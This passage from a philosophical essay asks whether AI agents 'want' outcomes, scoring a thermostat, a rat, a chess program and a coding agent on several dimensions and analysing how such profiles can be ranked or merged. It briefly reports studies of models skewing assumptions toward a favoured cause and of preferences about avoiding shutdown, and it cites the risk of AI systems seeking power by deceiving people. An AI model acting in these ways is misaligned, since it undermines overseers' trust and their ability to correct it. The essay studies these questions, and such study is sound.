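Choosing between outcomes is easier than deciding whether to work for one. Suppose an extra hour's work would raise a writer's chance of winning a competition by 5 percentage points. The hour is worth £5 to her if she values the prize at £100, and £50 if she values it at £1,000. If she values her free time at £20 an hour, she will work the extra hour only for the larger prize. To decide this, she has to connect the value of the prize with the effect of her effort, whereas she can choose £1,000 over £100 without thinking about effort.

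A language model might therefore have a coherent ranking of outcomes that it never uses to decide how hard to work. Or it might use the ranking only when its actions clearly affect the outcome. In the giraffe experiment, the model's number decides where the money goes. In the Bitcoin experiment, another attempt might complete the transfer. In the writing competition, a better essay only improves the chance of beating unknown rivals. Researchers could test this second explanation by repeating Zhou and Ackerman's experiment but promising that any essay above a certain standard will secure the outcome.

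The difference could also be due to the models, since Betley and colleagues tested more capable ones. Running both experiments on the same models would help separate these explanations.

### Objections to the null result

Preferred outcomes didn't improve the models' writing even when there was room for improvement. Zhou and Ackerman compared the writing for preferred outcomes with the ordinary writing that the models had improved on when urged to try harder. The writing for preferred outcomes won only 48.6 per cent of these comparisons (45.7 to 51.4), so the lack of improvement can't be explained by the models already writing as well as they could.

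This also addresses a subtler objection, that effort is no burden to a language model, so it has no reason to hold back for any outcome. These models did not always do their best, as they would have if that were true.

Another possibility is that the models didn't believe the prompt. It would be odd for the sponsor of an essay competition to save 1,000 people only if a particular essay won. Zhou and Ackerman could reply that harmful outcomes had an effect in the same kind of competition. That shows that the models took the outcome into account, but they may not have believed it was real. A model trained to avoid helping with harm might react to any mention of harm, even in an obviously fictional story. Allowing the models to reason before writing their essays made no difference, so they probably didn't just lack time to consider the outcome.

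The third objection is that *post-training*, the stage at which developers turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, may teach models to do equally good work whatever is at stake. Slama and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their results, and note that preferences might then reappear where the training has less influence. They also suggest that the preferences may be just associations learned from text, which produce consistent rankings but have little effect on behaviour.

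Zhou and Ackerman's results don't decide between these two explanations, because all their models had been through post-training. But the results would be less informative if the first explanation were right. A good translator may work just as carefully for a client she dislikes as for one she likes, and still care which of them succeeds. We can check by looking at what she does when she isn't working. The closest equivalent for a model may be a session of free time, but nobody has yet shown that what models do in these sessions matches the outcomes they say they prefer.

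### Stable goals and dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. They think language models clearly have the representations. For example, researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers could work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

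Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions to act. They ask whether what a model writes is stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

The newer experiments provide part of the evidence Goldstein and Levinstein are looking for. Wang and colleagues found stable dispositions to choose some tasks over others. But a desire for an outcome should affect more than one kind of behaviour, and Zhou and Ackerman tested models whose rankings predicted their further choices but did not affect their work.

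One way to look for a stable goal is to test whether a single set of priorities can explain many decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would decide, then work out which priorities best explain its decisions. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 20 per cent chance of having a disease and recommends treatment. If it weighs the risks consistently, it must count a missed disease as at least four times as bad as unnecessary treatment (0.8 / 0.2). If it then recommends against treating a similar patient with a 30 per cent chance, it must count a missed disease as no more than about 2.3 times as bad (0.7 / 0.3), so no single set of priorities explains both decisions. Wang and colleagues report that this research found only moderate coherence.

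Models' preferences also seem to change with how researchers measure them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard questions about preferences with their choices in strategic games. The models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in their answers than in the games. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models preferred to divide money equally, but that reframing the decision, for instance by hiding its social context, could change this. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the gap between the values models endorse and the choices they make depends partly on how researchers ask. They say that forcing a model to choose between two options mixes its preferences with other influences.

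Further training can change a model's dispositions as well. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of a model on documents that described AI users as either helpful or exploitative. The copies that read about exploitative users later sent less money to strangers in a trust game. People also become less trusting when they hear bad things about others, so this result doesn't show that the model had no wants before.

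A more puzzling kind of instability arises when a model plays different characters. MATS, a research programme, describes a study that found a representation of preference inside a model. The researchers trained a *probe*, a simple detector, on the model's internal activity while it acted as a helpful assistant. The probe could also predict and steer the model's choices when the model played other characters, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the assistant's.

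This is some of the best evidence that a language model has an internal state that favours one option and helps drive its choice. Even the minimal description of wanting requires such a state. But the same mechanism can favour opposite things depending on which character the model is playing, so if these states are wants, they may belong to the character rather than to the model.

### The working list for language models

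The table applies the working list of dimensions to language models, with separate entries for felt and functional valence. It pools results from different models, so the profile may not match any single model.

| Dimension | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to an outcome's current value | Untested | None of these experiments lowered an outcome's value after a model had learned to pursue it |
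| Persistence by varied means | Weakly supported | Claude models often changed their assumptions until an estimate helped the good cause |
| Trade-offs in a common currency | Supported within one kind of outcome | A single ranking predicted most choices in each domain |
| Effort that rises with what is at stake | Contradicted for writing | Preferred outcomes didn't improve writing, although some agents retried more for recipients they liked |
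| Stability across contexts | Contradicted across kinds of task | Rankings were stable when researchers repeated similar questions, but preferences changed between questions and games |
| Functional valence | Weakly supported | A probe could predict and steer a model's choices |
| Felt valence | Untested | None of these experiments measured experience |

The entry for trade-offs is limited because Zhou and Ackerman estimated utilities separately in each domain. Their results show how a model compares giraffes with humans, but not how it compares either with a change in tax policy. Slama and colleagues cite an experiment that tested trade-offs specific to AI, such as avoiding shutdown, and found that most models had no unified set of preferences.

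The most important gap in the evidence is about sensitivity to current value. Neither Zhou and Ackerman's comparison of high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes nor the experiment with the useless key was an outcome devaluation test.

Zhou and Ackerman suggest that models may also lack the feelings that would accompany such preferences in humans, but this goes further than their evidence. Wanting and liking depend on partly different processes in rats, so a system's failure to work harder for an outcome is weak evidence about whether it would enjoy that outcome.

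### Implications for a single scale

The best evidence for a single scale in language models is that more capable models have stronger preferences between tasks and, less certainly, more coherent ones. If every other dimension of wanting also rose with capability, we could roughly rank models by how much they want things.

Effort doesn't fit this pattern so far. All seven models Zhou and Ackerman tested ranked outcomes coherently, but none reliably wrote better for the outcomes it preferred. So we can't predict a high effort score from a high coherence score.

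Someone who favours a single scale could reply that the dimensions develop in a fixed order. Perhaps models first acquire coherent preferences and only later begin to work harder for what they prefer. The more capable agents that kept trying to send Bitcoin to recipients they liked would fit this account. If so, language models could have their own scale, with coherent choice lower on it and motivated effort higher.

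Rats would not fit on that ladder. They work harder for food they value more, but they can't choose consistently among more than a hundred outcomes, such as saving giraffes or saving humans. If bandwidth counts towards the trade-off score, the language models that Zhou and Ackerman tested score higher than rats on trade-offs and lower on effort, so neither is ahead on both. The comparison is rough because the rats worked for real food, while the models worked for outcomes described in text.

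## What a profile can say about wanting and what is lost without one order

Most people would like to know whether a coding agent wants to finish its program, and whether it wants this more than a hungry rat wants food. A profile that compares rats and language models one dimension at a time doesn't settle either question by itself. Answering the first also takes a rule about which scores are enough to count as wanting. We can answer the second only if one of the two scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, or if we have a way of merging the scores.

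### From a profile to a verdict

The table gives rough scores for four systems on the working list of dimensions. The outcomes are a warm room for the thermostat, food for the rat, winning for the chess program and a finished program for the AI agent, which is a coding agent from late 2026. Some of the agent's scores come from experiments on language models in general.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Rat | Chess program | AI agent |
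|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to current value | No | Yes | Yes | Untested |
| Persistence by varied means | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade-offs in a common currency | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effort that rises with the stakes | No | Yes | No | Mixed |
| Stability across contexts | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Functional valence | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Felt valence | No | Probably | No | Unknown |

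The chess program is an older kind that searches through future positions and scores each one by a rule its programmers wrote. It does surprisingly well. If a programmer changes the rule so that queens are worthless, on its next move the program stops protecting its queen, without relearning anything. It will give up a pawn for a better position, and if its opponent blocks one attack, it looks for another. But with the same time per move, it searches no harder in a world championship than in a practice game.

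The thermostat's only yes is for stability. Once someone sets it to 68 degrees, it favours 68 degrees in any weather.

There are at least four rules for turning a profile like these into a verdict:

- *Gate*: a system wants the outcome if it scores above zero on one chosen dimension.
- *Quorum*: it wants the outcome if it scores above zero on enough dimensions, whichever they are.
- *One theory*: it wants the outcome if it has what a particular theory of desire makes essential.
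- *Agreement*: we give a verdict only if all the main theories of desire give the same one.

The next table applies them. The gate is minimal goal-directedness, which Dung uses for agency, and the quorum is four of the seven dimensions.

| Rule | Thermostat | Rat | Chess program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quorum | No | Yes | Yes | Undecided |
| Motivational theory | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
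| Evaluative theory | No | Disputed | Disputed | Untested |
| Pleasure theory | No | Probably | No | Unknown |
| Reward-learning theory | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Agreement of the four theories | Agreed no | Nearly agreed yes | No agreement | Still open |

Almost every system passes the gate. Even the thermostat seems to pass, because it keeps a room near one temperature through draughts and cold nights. There is some doubt under Dung's test, which is whether it helps to attribute a goal to the system, because Bennett's engineer can predict the thermostat just as well from the temperatures at which its switch opens and closes.

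We could instead say that a system wants an outcome only if it is sensitive to the outcome's current value. That would exclude the thermostat, but also the heroin addicts who seemed to want a dose they had rated as worthless.

The quorum gives an odder result. The chess program scores on five dimensions and passes, but the AI agent scores on three and might score on three more, so we can't yet say whether it passes. Few people would accept that an old chess program is a clearer case of wanting than an agent that can discuss what it is trying to do.

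Linguists have studied rules of this kind because many ordinary words depend on several dimensions. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) describes a proposal by Galit Sassoon that such words differ in how many dimensions they require. On this proposal, someone is healthy only if they meet the standard on every dimension, but sick if they fall short on just one. Someone is intelligent if they meet it on enough dimensions.

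If "wants" required every dimension, as "healthy" does, only the rat would definitely want anything, and only if it has feelings. If one dimension were enough, as with "sick", the thermostat would want a warm room. A quorum requires several dimensions but not all of them, as "intelligent" does, and somebody has to decide how many are enough.

A quorum also ignores which dimensions a system scores on. A machine that scored only on trade-offs, effort, stability and functional valence would reach the quorum of four without having anything that the main theories of desire treat as essential. Splitting a dimension can change the result too. If we counted the bandwidth and acuity of trade-offs separately, the AI agent might gain a fourth point without any change in its behaviour.

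A quorum makes more sense if the dimensions are evidence of wanting, as symptoms are evidence of a disease. Dung and Newen refine this idea for consciousness by giving some indicators more weight. But evidence that is strong for animals may be weak for machines. A rat's trade-offs suggest that something in the rat favours sugar, whereas the chess program makes trade-offs because its programmers gave it a single score to maximise.

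The third rule requires no counting, because we use a theory of desire to choose which dimensions to look at. Those dimensions may still fit the theory imperfectly. For the evaluative theory, the closest available test is sensitivity to an outcome's current value. The rat passes this test but may not represent anything as good, and the same may be true of a program that gives a chess position a high score.

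On the reward-learning theory, the older chess program wants nothing because it doesn't learn. A program that taught itself chess by playing for the reward of winning might want something, even if it chose the same moves. The AI agent is harder to judge. Its developers probably used reinforcement learning to train the underlying model, but this training has usually ended before the agent starts a user's task. Someone who holds the theory would have to say whether past learning is enough for the agent to want something.

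Requiring all the theories to agree is the most cautious rule, and it gives a firm answer only for the thermostat. A less strict rule would weight each theory by how likely we think it is to be right. Suppose someone gives the motivational theory a 40 per cent chance of being right and each of the other three 20 per cent. The chance that the chess program wants to win is then between 40 and 60 per cent, depending on how the dispute about the evaluative theory turns out. For the AI agent, the range is from 40 to 100 per cent. These ranges depend on the chosen weights and assume that one of the four theories is right.

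### Whether profiles dodge the question

Neither a capacity profile nor a linear scale settles whether an AI agent wants anything. Someone who asks may be annoyed to get a profile of seven scores and be told that the answer depends on the theory, and that complaint is fair. With a linear scale, we would still need to know what it measures and where on it wanting begins.

The linear scales researchers have proposed differ on both points. McShea and Babcock put a ball in a bowl near the bottom of their scale, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares treat the thermostat as the first real step on theirs. We can't tell from a thermostat's place on either scale whether it wants a warm room.

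For the four systems in the table, everyone might be able to agree on one order and disagree only about the cut-off. From lowest to highest, the order would be thermostat, chess program, AI agent, rat. A motivational theorist would put the cut-off just above the thermostat, and a pleasure theorist who thought that AI agents feel nothing would put it just below the rat.

This arrangement fails for the Weather Watchers, which have feelings about the weather but can't move. On the pleasure theory, they want sunshine and the chess program wants nothing, so they must rank above it. On the motivational theory, they must rank below it, because the chess program wants to win and the Weather Watchers, which can't act, want nothing. No single ladder has a cut-off that suits both theories, so choosing a ladder already rules out some theories of desire.

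The complaint is stronger if it is about flexibility. A company that would prefer its agents to want nothing could look at the table of verdicts and then adopt the pleasure theory, and a campaigner for the agents could adopt the motivational theory in the same way. Researchers can guard against this by stating their theory and thresholds before testing. A published ladder with a fixed cut-off would also help, as long as nobody chose it after seeing where the systems would land.

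A profile is useful in practice because it shows which missing result matters to which theory. For example, a good outcome devaluation test on the AI agent would matter a great deal to someone who accepts the evaluative theory, but much less to someone who accepts the pleasure theory and doubts that the agent feels anything.

### How often dominance can rank two systems

Claiming that A wants something more than B does raises different problems from claiming that A wants it. On Dung's literal reading of the parallel claim about agency, A has higher agency than B if A dominates B.

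The account can make sense of both overall claims about who has more agency and finer ones, such as that A is higher on planning and B on autonomy, which Dung sees as an advantage. But if "higher agency" means only dominance, many overall claims will be false in both directions. It may be false that a rat has higher agency than a coding agent, false that the coding agent has higher agency than the rat, and false that they are equal.

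Ranking systems' wanting by dominance can leave even easy-looking pairs unranked. The AI agent scores on at least two dimensions where the thermostat scores nothing, but it does not dominate the thermostat, because the thermostat is more stable. We could add a gate that a system passes only if it persists by varied means. The thermostat's stability would then no longer count, and the agent would dominate it. But we would need a reason for the gate other than that it produces this ranking.

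We can calculate how often dominance would rank two systems if their scores were random. Suppose there are d dimensions and no ties. If we know nothing else about the two systems, each has an even chance of being ahead on any one dimension. Suppose also that the dimensions are independent, so that being ahead on one makes a system no more likely to be ahead on another. The chance that the first system is ahead on all of them is 1/2 multiplied by itself d times, or 2^(−d). The second system has the same chance. Dominance ranks the pair in either case, so the chance of a ranking is

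2 × 2^(−d) = 2^(1−d)

If the dimensions are independent, the chance that one of two systems dominates the other, meaning it scores higher on every dimension, is 1/2 for two dimensions, 1/4 for three and 1/16 for five. With five dimensions, we would expect dominance to rank only about 12 of the 190 pairs among 20 systems.

Mathematicians call the same model a random k-dimensional order. *Linear Extensions and Comparable Pairs in Partial Orders* (2016) constructs one by taking k independent random rankings of the same items and putting x below y only if x is below y in every ranking. Engineers face a similar problem when they look for designs that do well on several objectives at once, such as cost, weight and strength. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) reports tests with between 2 and 20 objectives. As the number grew, there were fewer pairs in which one solution dominated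 the other, and more solutions were not dominated by any other.

Real dimensions are rarely independent. If systems that score high on one tend to score high on another, dominance will rank more pairs. For two dimensions there is an exact formula. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, cite a result by Sheppard about two normally distributed variables with an average of zero and a correlation of ρ. The chance that both are positive is

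1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π

We can apply this to the differences between two systems' scores. If scores on the two dimensions are normally distributed with correlation ρ, and we pick two systems at random, the differences between them have the same correlation. The first system dominates if both differences are positive, and the second dominates if both are negative. These are equally likely, so the chance of a ranking is twice Sheppard's figure:

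1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

With no correlation, this gives 1/2, as before. At ρ = 0.8, arcsin(ρ) is about 0.927 radians and the chance is about 0.8, so about one pair in five remains unranked even though the two dimensions are closely related. At 0.95, about one pair in ten is still unranked. Dominance ranks fewer pairs when the correlation is negative, and only a third of them at −0.5.

Pinasco and colleagues also give a formula for any number of dimensions that are all equally correlated with one another. It leads to these chances of a ranking:

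| Dimensions | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

The middle column follows 2/(d + 1). When the correlation is 1/2, we can treat the difference on each dimension as the sum of two random parts with equal variance, one shared by all the dimensions and one specific to that dimension. The first system is ahead on every dimension only if the shared part outweighs the most unfavorable of the separate parts. The chance of this is 1/(d + 1), because it is the same as the chance that one particular draw is the largest of d + 1 draws that are all equally likely to be the largest. We double it because the second system is just as likely to be ahead on every dimension.

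Correlation matters more as the number of dimensions grows. A correlation of 0.8 raises the chance that two profiles can be ranked from 0.50 to 0.80 with two dimensions, and from 0.06 to 0.58 with five. *On the Approximability of Boolean Max-k-CSP* (2026) proves a related result for correlations that may differ from one another. Under certain conditions, the chance that every variable is positive is exponentially larger than it would be if the variables were independent.

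For competence, Epoch AI found correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 between benchmarks. With correlations that high and roughly normal scores, dominance would rank about three-quarters of pairs of AI models on two benchmarks, though probably a smaller share among models released at about the same time. Nobody has measured the correlations between dimensions of wanting across a wide range of systems, so we don't know which column of the table is closest to the truth.

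Coarse scores also let dominance rank more pairs, because a system can tie with another on some dimensions and lead on the rest. If each score were equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, dominance would rank about 19 per cent of pairs on five independent dimensions, compared with 6 per cent if ties were impossible. But more precise measurement could undo a ranking by breaking a tie in favour of the lower-ranked system. Primates dominate rodents in Dung and Newen's profiles partly because the two groups tie on five of the twelve scores.

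### Why no way of merging scores is neutral

When dominance leaves too many pairs unranked, we can merge the scores into one, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden explain why this can't be done neutrally. They discuss adjectives such as "healthy", "democratic" and "athletic", but they think verbs can be multidimensional too, so their argument may well apply to "wants".

They compare the dimensions of an adjective to voters. Each voter ranks the candidates, and an election turns those rankings into a single result. In the same way, each dimension of health ranks people, and "healthier" seems to require a single overall ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Adapted to dimensions, the conditions on a merging rule are:

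- It uses only the order of the systems on each dimension, not the size of the gaps between them.
- It produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- It works for every possible set of scores.
- It ranks x above y if x is ahead on every dimension.
- Its ranking of x and y depends only on how those two score, not on any third system.
- It doesn't let one dimension decide every comparison on which that dimension separates the two systems.

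With three or more systems, no rule meets all six conditions. This more likely means that one of the conditions is wrong than that nothing is ever healthier overall than anything else. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find the second conclusion implausible because people use words like "healthier" successfully all the time.

*Majority rule* gives up transitivity. It ranks x above y if x is ahead on more dimensions. Suppose that we compare a rat, an AI agent and a chess program on three dimensions, with these plausible orders from highest to lowest:

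- Effort that rises with the stakes: rat, agent, chess program.
- Number of considerations weighed at once: agent, chess program, rat.
- Stability across contexts: chess program, rat, agent.

The rat scores higher than the agent on effort and stability. The agent scores higher than the chess program on effort and the number of considerations. But the chess program scores higher than the rat on the number of considerations and stability. Each system therefore ranks above one of the others and below the other, so an ethics committee could not use this result to decide which to protect first.

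*Dominance* gives up completeness. It has a good claim to be neutral, because the economist John Weymark proved that it is the only rule that treats every dimension alike and meets a set of conditions much like Arrow's, without completeness. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reply that equal treatment makes sense for voters, who deserve fairness, but not for dimensions, some of which may matter more than others. Some dimensions of wanting clearly do matter more. Someone who accepts the evaluative theory should care far more about sensitivity to an outcome's value than about stability, and would not want a small lead in stability to block a ranking.

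They also think dominance leaves implausibly many pairs unranked. Suppose one system scores 3 for persistence and 0 for sensitivity to value, and another scores 2.9 and 3. Most people would rank the second system higher overall, but dominance does not rank the pair because it depends only on which system scores higher on each capacity, not by how much.

*Weighted sums* take the size of the gaps into account, so they drop the condition that only order matters. To use them, we need to know how much a gap on one dimension is worth on another, such as how many extra lever presses equal one extra point for sensitivity to value. Infinitely many sets of weights are possible, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer any of them.

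Another option is to raise each score to a power that reflects its importance, then multiply the results. This requires scales with a true zero, such as length or weight, and doesn't settle which powers to use. As with the geometric mean, a zero on any dimension makes the overall score zero.

Different dimensions may also need different kinds of scale. We can count lever presses, and 40 is twice as many as 20. But a score of 2 for stability may mean only that a system is more stable than one that scored 1. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Jacob Nebel discuss a proof that seems to rule out any reasonable way of merging dimensions measured on different kinds of scale. They argue that the proof assumes too narrow a view of measurement, but they don't propose a method of their own and suspect that no single method suits every case.

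D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that comparisons such as "healthier" are often vague, because in most contexts several merging rules are acceptable. If x ranks above y under all of them, x is definitely healthier. If the acceptable rules disagree, it is indefinite which is healthier, just as it can be indefinite whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Even then, D'Ambrosio and Hedden are inclined to think that either x is at least as healthy as y or y is at least as healthy as x, though it is vague which.

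That is a real alternative to Dung's reading. If "more agency" means dominance, then once we have the profiles of a rat and an AI agent, there is nothing more to learn about which has more agency. On the vagueness view, it may be true that one has at least as much agency as the other, although no fact settles which. An ethics committee could not rank the two on either view. But the vagueness view does let us rank lopsided pairs such as (3, 0) and (2.9, 3), because every merging rule that people would seriously consider puts the second system ahead.

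### What people lose without a single order

Unlike a profile, a linear scale ranks every pair of systems, gives rules a single threshold to refer to, and predicts which capacity a system will have next.

#### A verdict for every pair

With profiles instead of a single scale, the ethics committee that can protect only one of two animals would have no overall ranking to guide it. Suppose the animals are A and B from the first example, which score (3, 1) and (1, 3) on planning and sensitivity to value. A defender of profiles can reply that the committee doesn't need an overall ranking, because if it is worried about pain, it should compare what the animals can feel and ignore how far ahead they plan.

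The committee can also rank more pairs by agreeing roughly on the weights. Suppose its members agree only that neither dimension should count more than twice as much as the other, and they compare an animal that scores (3, 1) with one that scores (0, 2). Neither dominates, but the first wins by 4 to 2 with equal weights, by 7 to 2 if planning counts double and by 5 to 4 if sensitivity to value counts double. It therefore wins under every set of weights the committee accepts.

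For two independent dimensions with normally distributed scores and equal spread, we can rank half of all pairs by dominance. If we exclude weights more lopsided than two to one, we can rank about 80 per cent. Rough agreement about weights therefore lets us rank as many pairs as a correlation of 0.8 between the dimensions would.

But A and B are among the pairs that stay unranked, because either can rank higher depending on which weights in the agreed range are used. The method also requires scores that measure the size of gaps, and nobody has such scores for how strongly different species feel. The committee would have to decide another way, such as by protecting the rarer animal or tossing a coin. With a linear scale, the committee would not face that choice, but only because whoever built the scale had already chosen the weights.

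#### One threshold for rules and moral concern

Laws often need a cutoff. With a single scale, a rule could cover every system above a certain level, which would be simple to state and fairly simple to check. A profile has several dimensions, so lawmakers would have to decide which ones count and whether a system must pass the threshold on one, some or all of them.

Defenders of profiles can say that a single line was always a poor idea, because different protections depend on different capacities. Dung sketches how this might work for moral status, without endorsing the view that agency can ground it. A system without minimal goal-directedness has no interests that come from agency. A system that plans far ahead can have long-term goals. Death is arguably bad partly because it frustrates such goals, so planning may bear on whether killing or deleting the system is wrong. A system that can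 reflect on its interests and endorse them may come to care about them in a way that makes them matter morally.

On most views, moral status depends on the ability to have pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Lawmakers could therefore tie a rule about pain to that ability and a rule about killing to the ability to plan, perhaps only for systems that already have moral status on other grounds. A fish might then be entitled to protection from pain even if it made no plans.

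Separate thresholds have problems too. Suppose three rules each require a score of 2 on a different dimension. A system that scores 1.9 on all three gets no protection, while one that scores 2 on one dimension and 0 on the others gets some. Lawmakers could add a rule for systems that come close on several dimensions, but that rule would need a way to combine the scores.

Thresholds may also fail when systems can make up for a low score. Dung suggests that goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning all affect how likely an AI system is to seek power in dangerous ways. A regulator might therefore decide to act only when a system scores high on all four. But a system that can't affect the world directly might deceive people into acting for it, or gain autonomy and efficacy over time, so low scores on those two dimensions do not rule out catastrophe, as Dung points out.

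A single threshold would not necessarily do better. In the Functional Intentionality Test, which averages its scores, a one-point difference on one dimension can change how closely people should supervise a system. But a regulator using one number has only one cutoff to justify. Nobody has shown how to write rules based on profiles that are simple enough to enforce and still treat near misses fairly.

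#### A prediction of what comes next

If capacities always appeared in a fixed order, we could infer from a system's position in that order what it could already do and predict what it would learn to do next. We can't make that prediction from a list of independent dimensions. It would be especially useful to AI developers, who would like to know what a new model will be capable of before they release it.

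Birch and colleagues can begin to reply, since they welcome correlations between dimensions as discoveries. Researchers who keep the dimensions separate can find out whether there is a fixed order. Seven yes-or-no dimensions give 128 possible profiles, but a strict ladder allows only eight of them, from all no to all yes. If nearly every system had one of those eight, we would have evidence for a ladder and could go back to using one.

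The rough scores given earlier don't fit any such order. The thermostat is stable across contexts but can't change its methods, so stability would have to come first, whereas the AI agent changes its methods but isn't stable, so persistence by varied means would have to come first. Someone who favours a ladder could reply that a thermostat's stability is too simple to count as the same capacity. That may be right, but a profile theorist can then ask for a definition of stability that excludes the thermostat without assuming the rest of the ladder.

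The reply also doesn't settle whether coding agents will start working harder for outcomes they prefer. A correlation that holds across animals may not hold for machines, which people build and train in different ways. Even a strong correlation across existing models might not last if developers changed how they trained the next ones. To make the prediction, we would need to know what produces that kind of effort in a system, and no profile yet includes that information.
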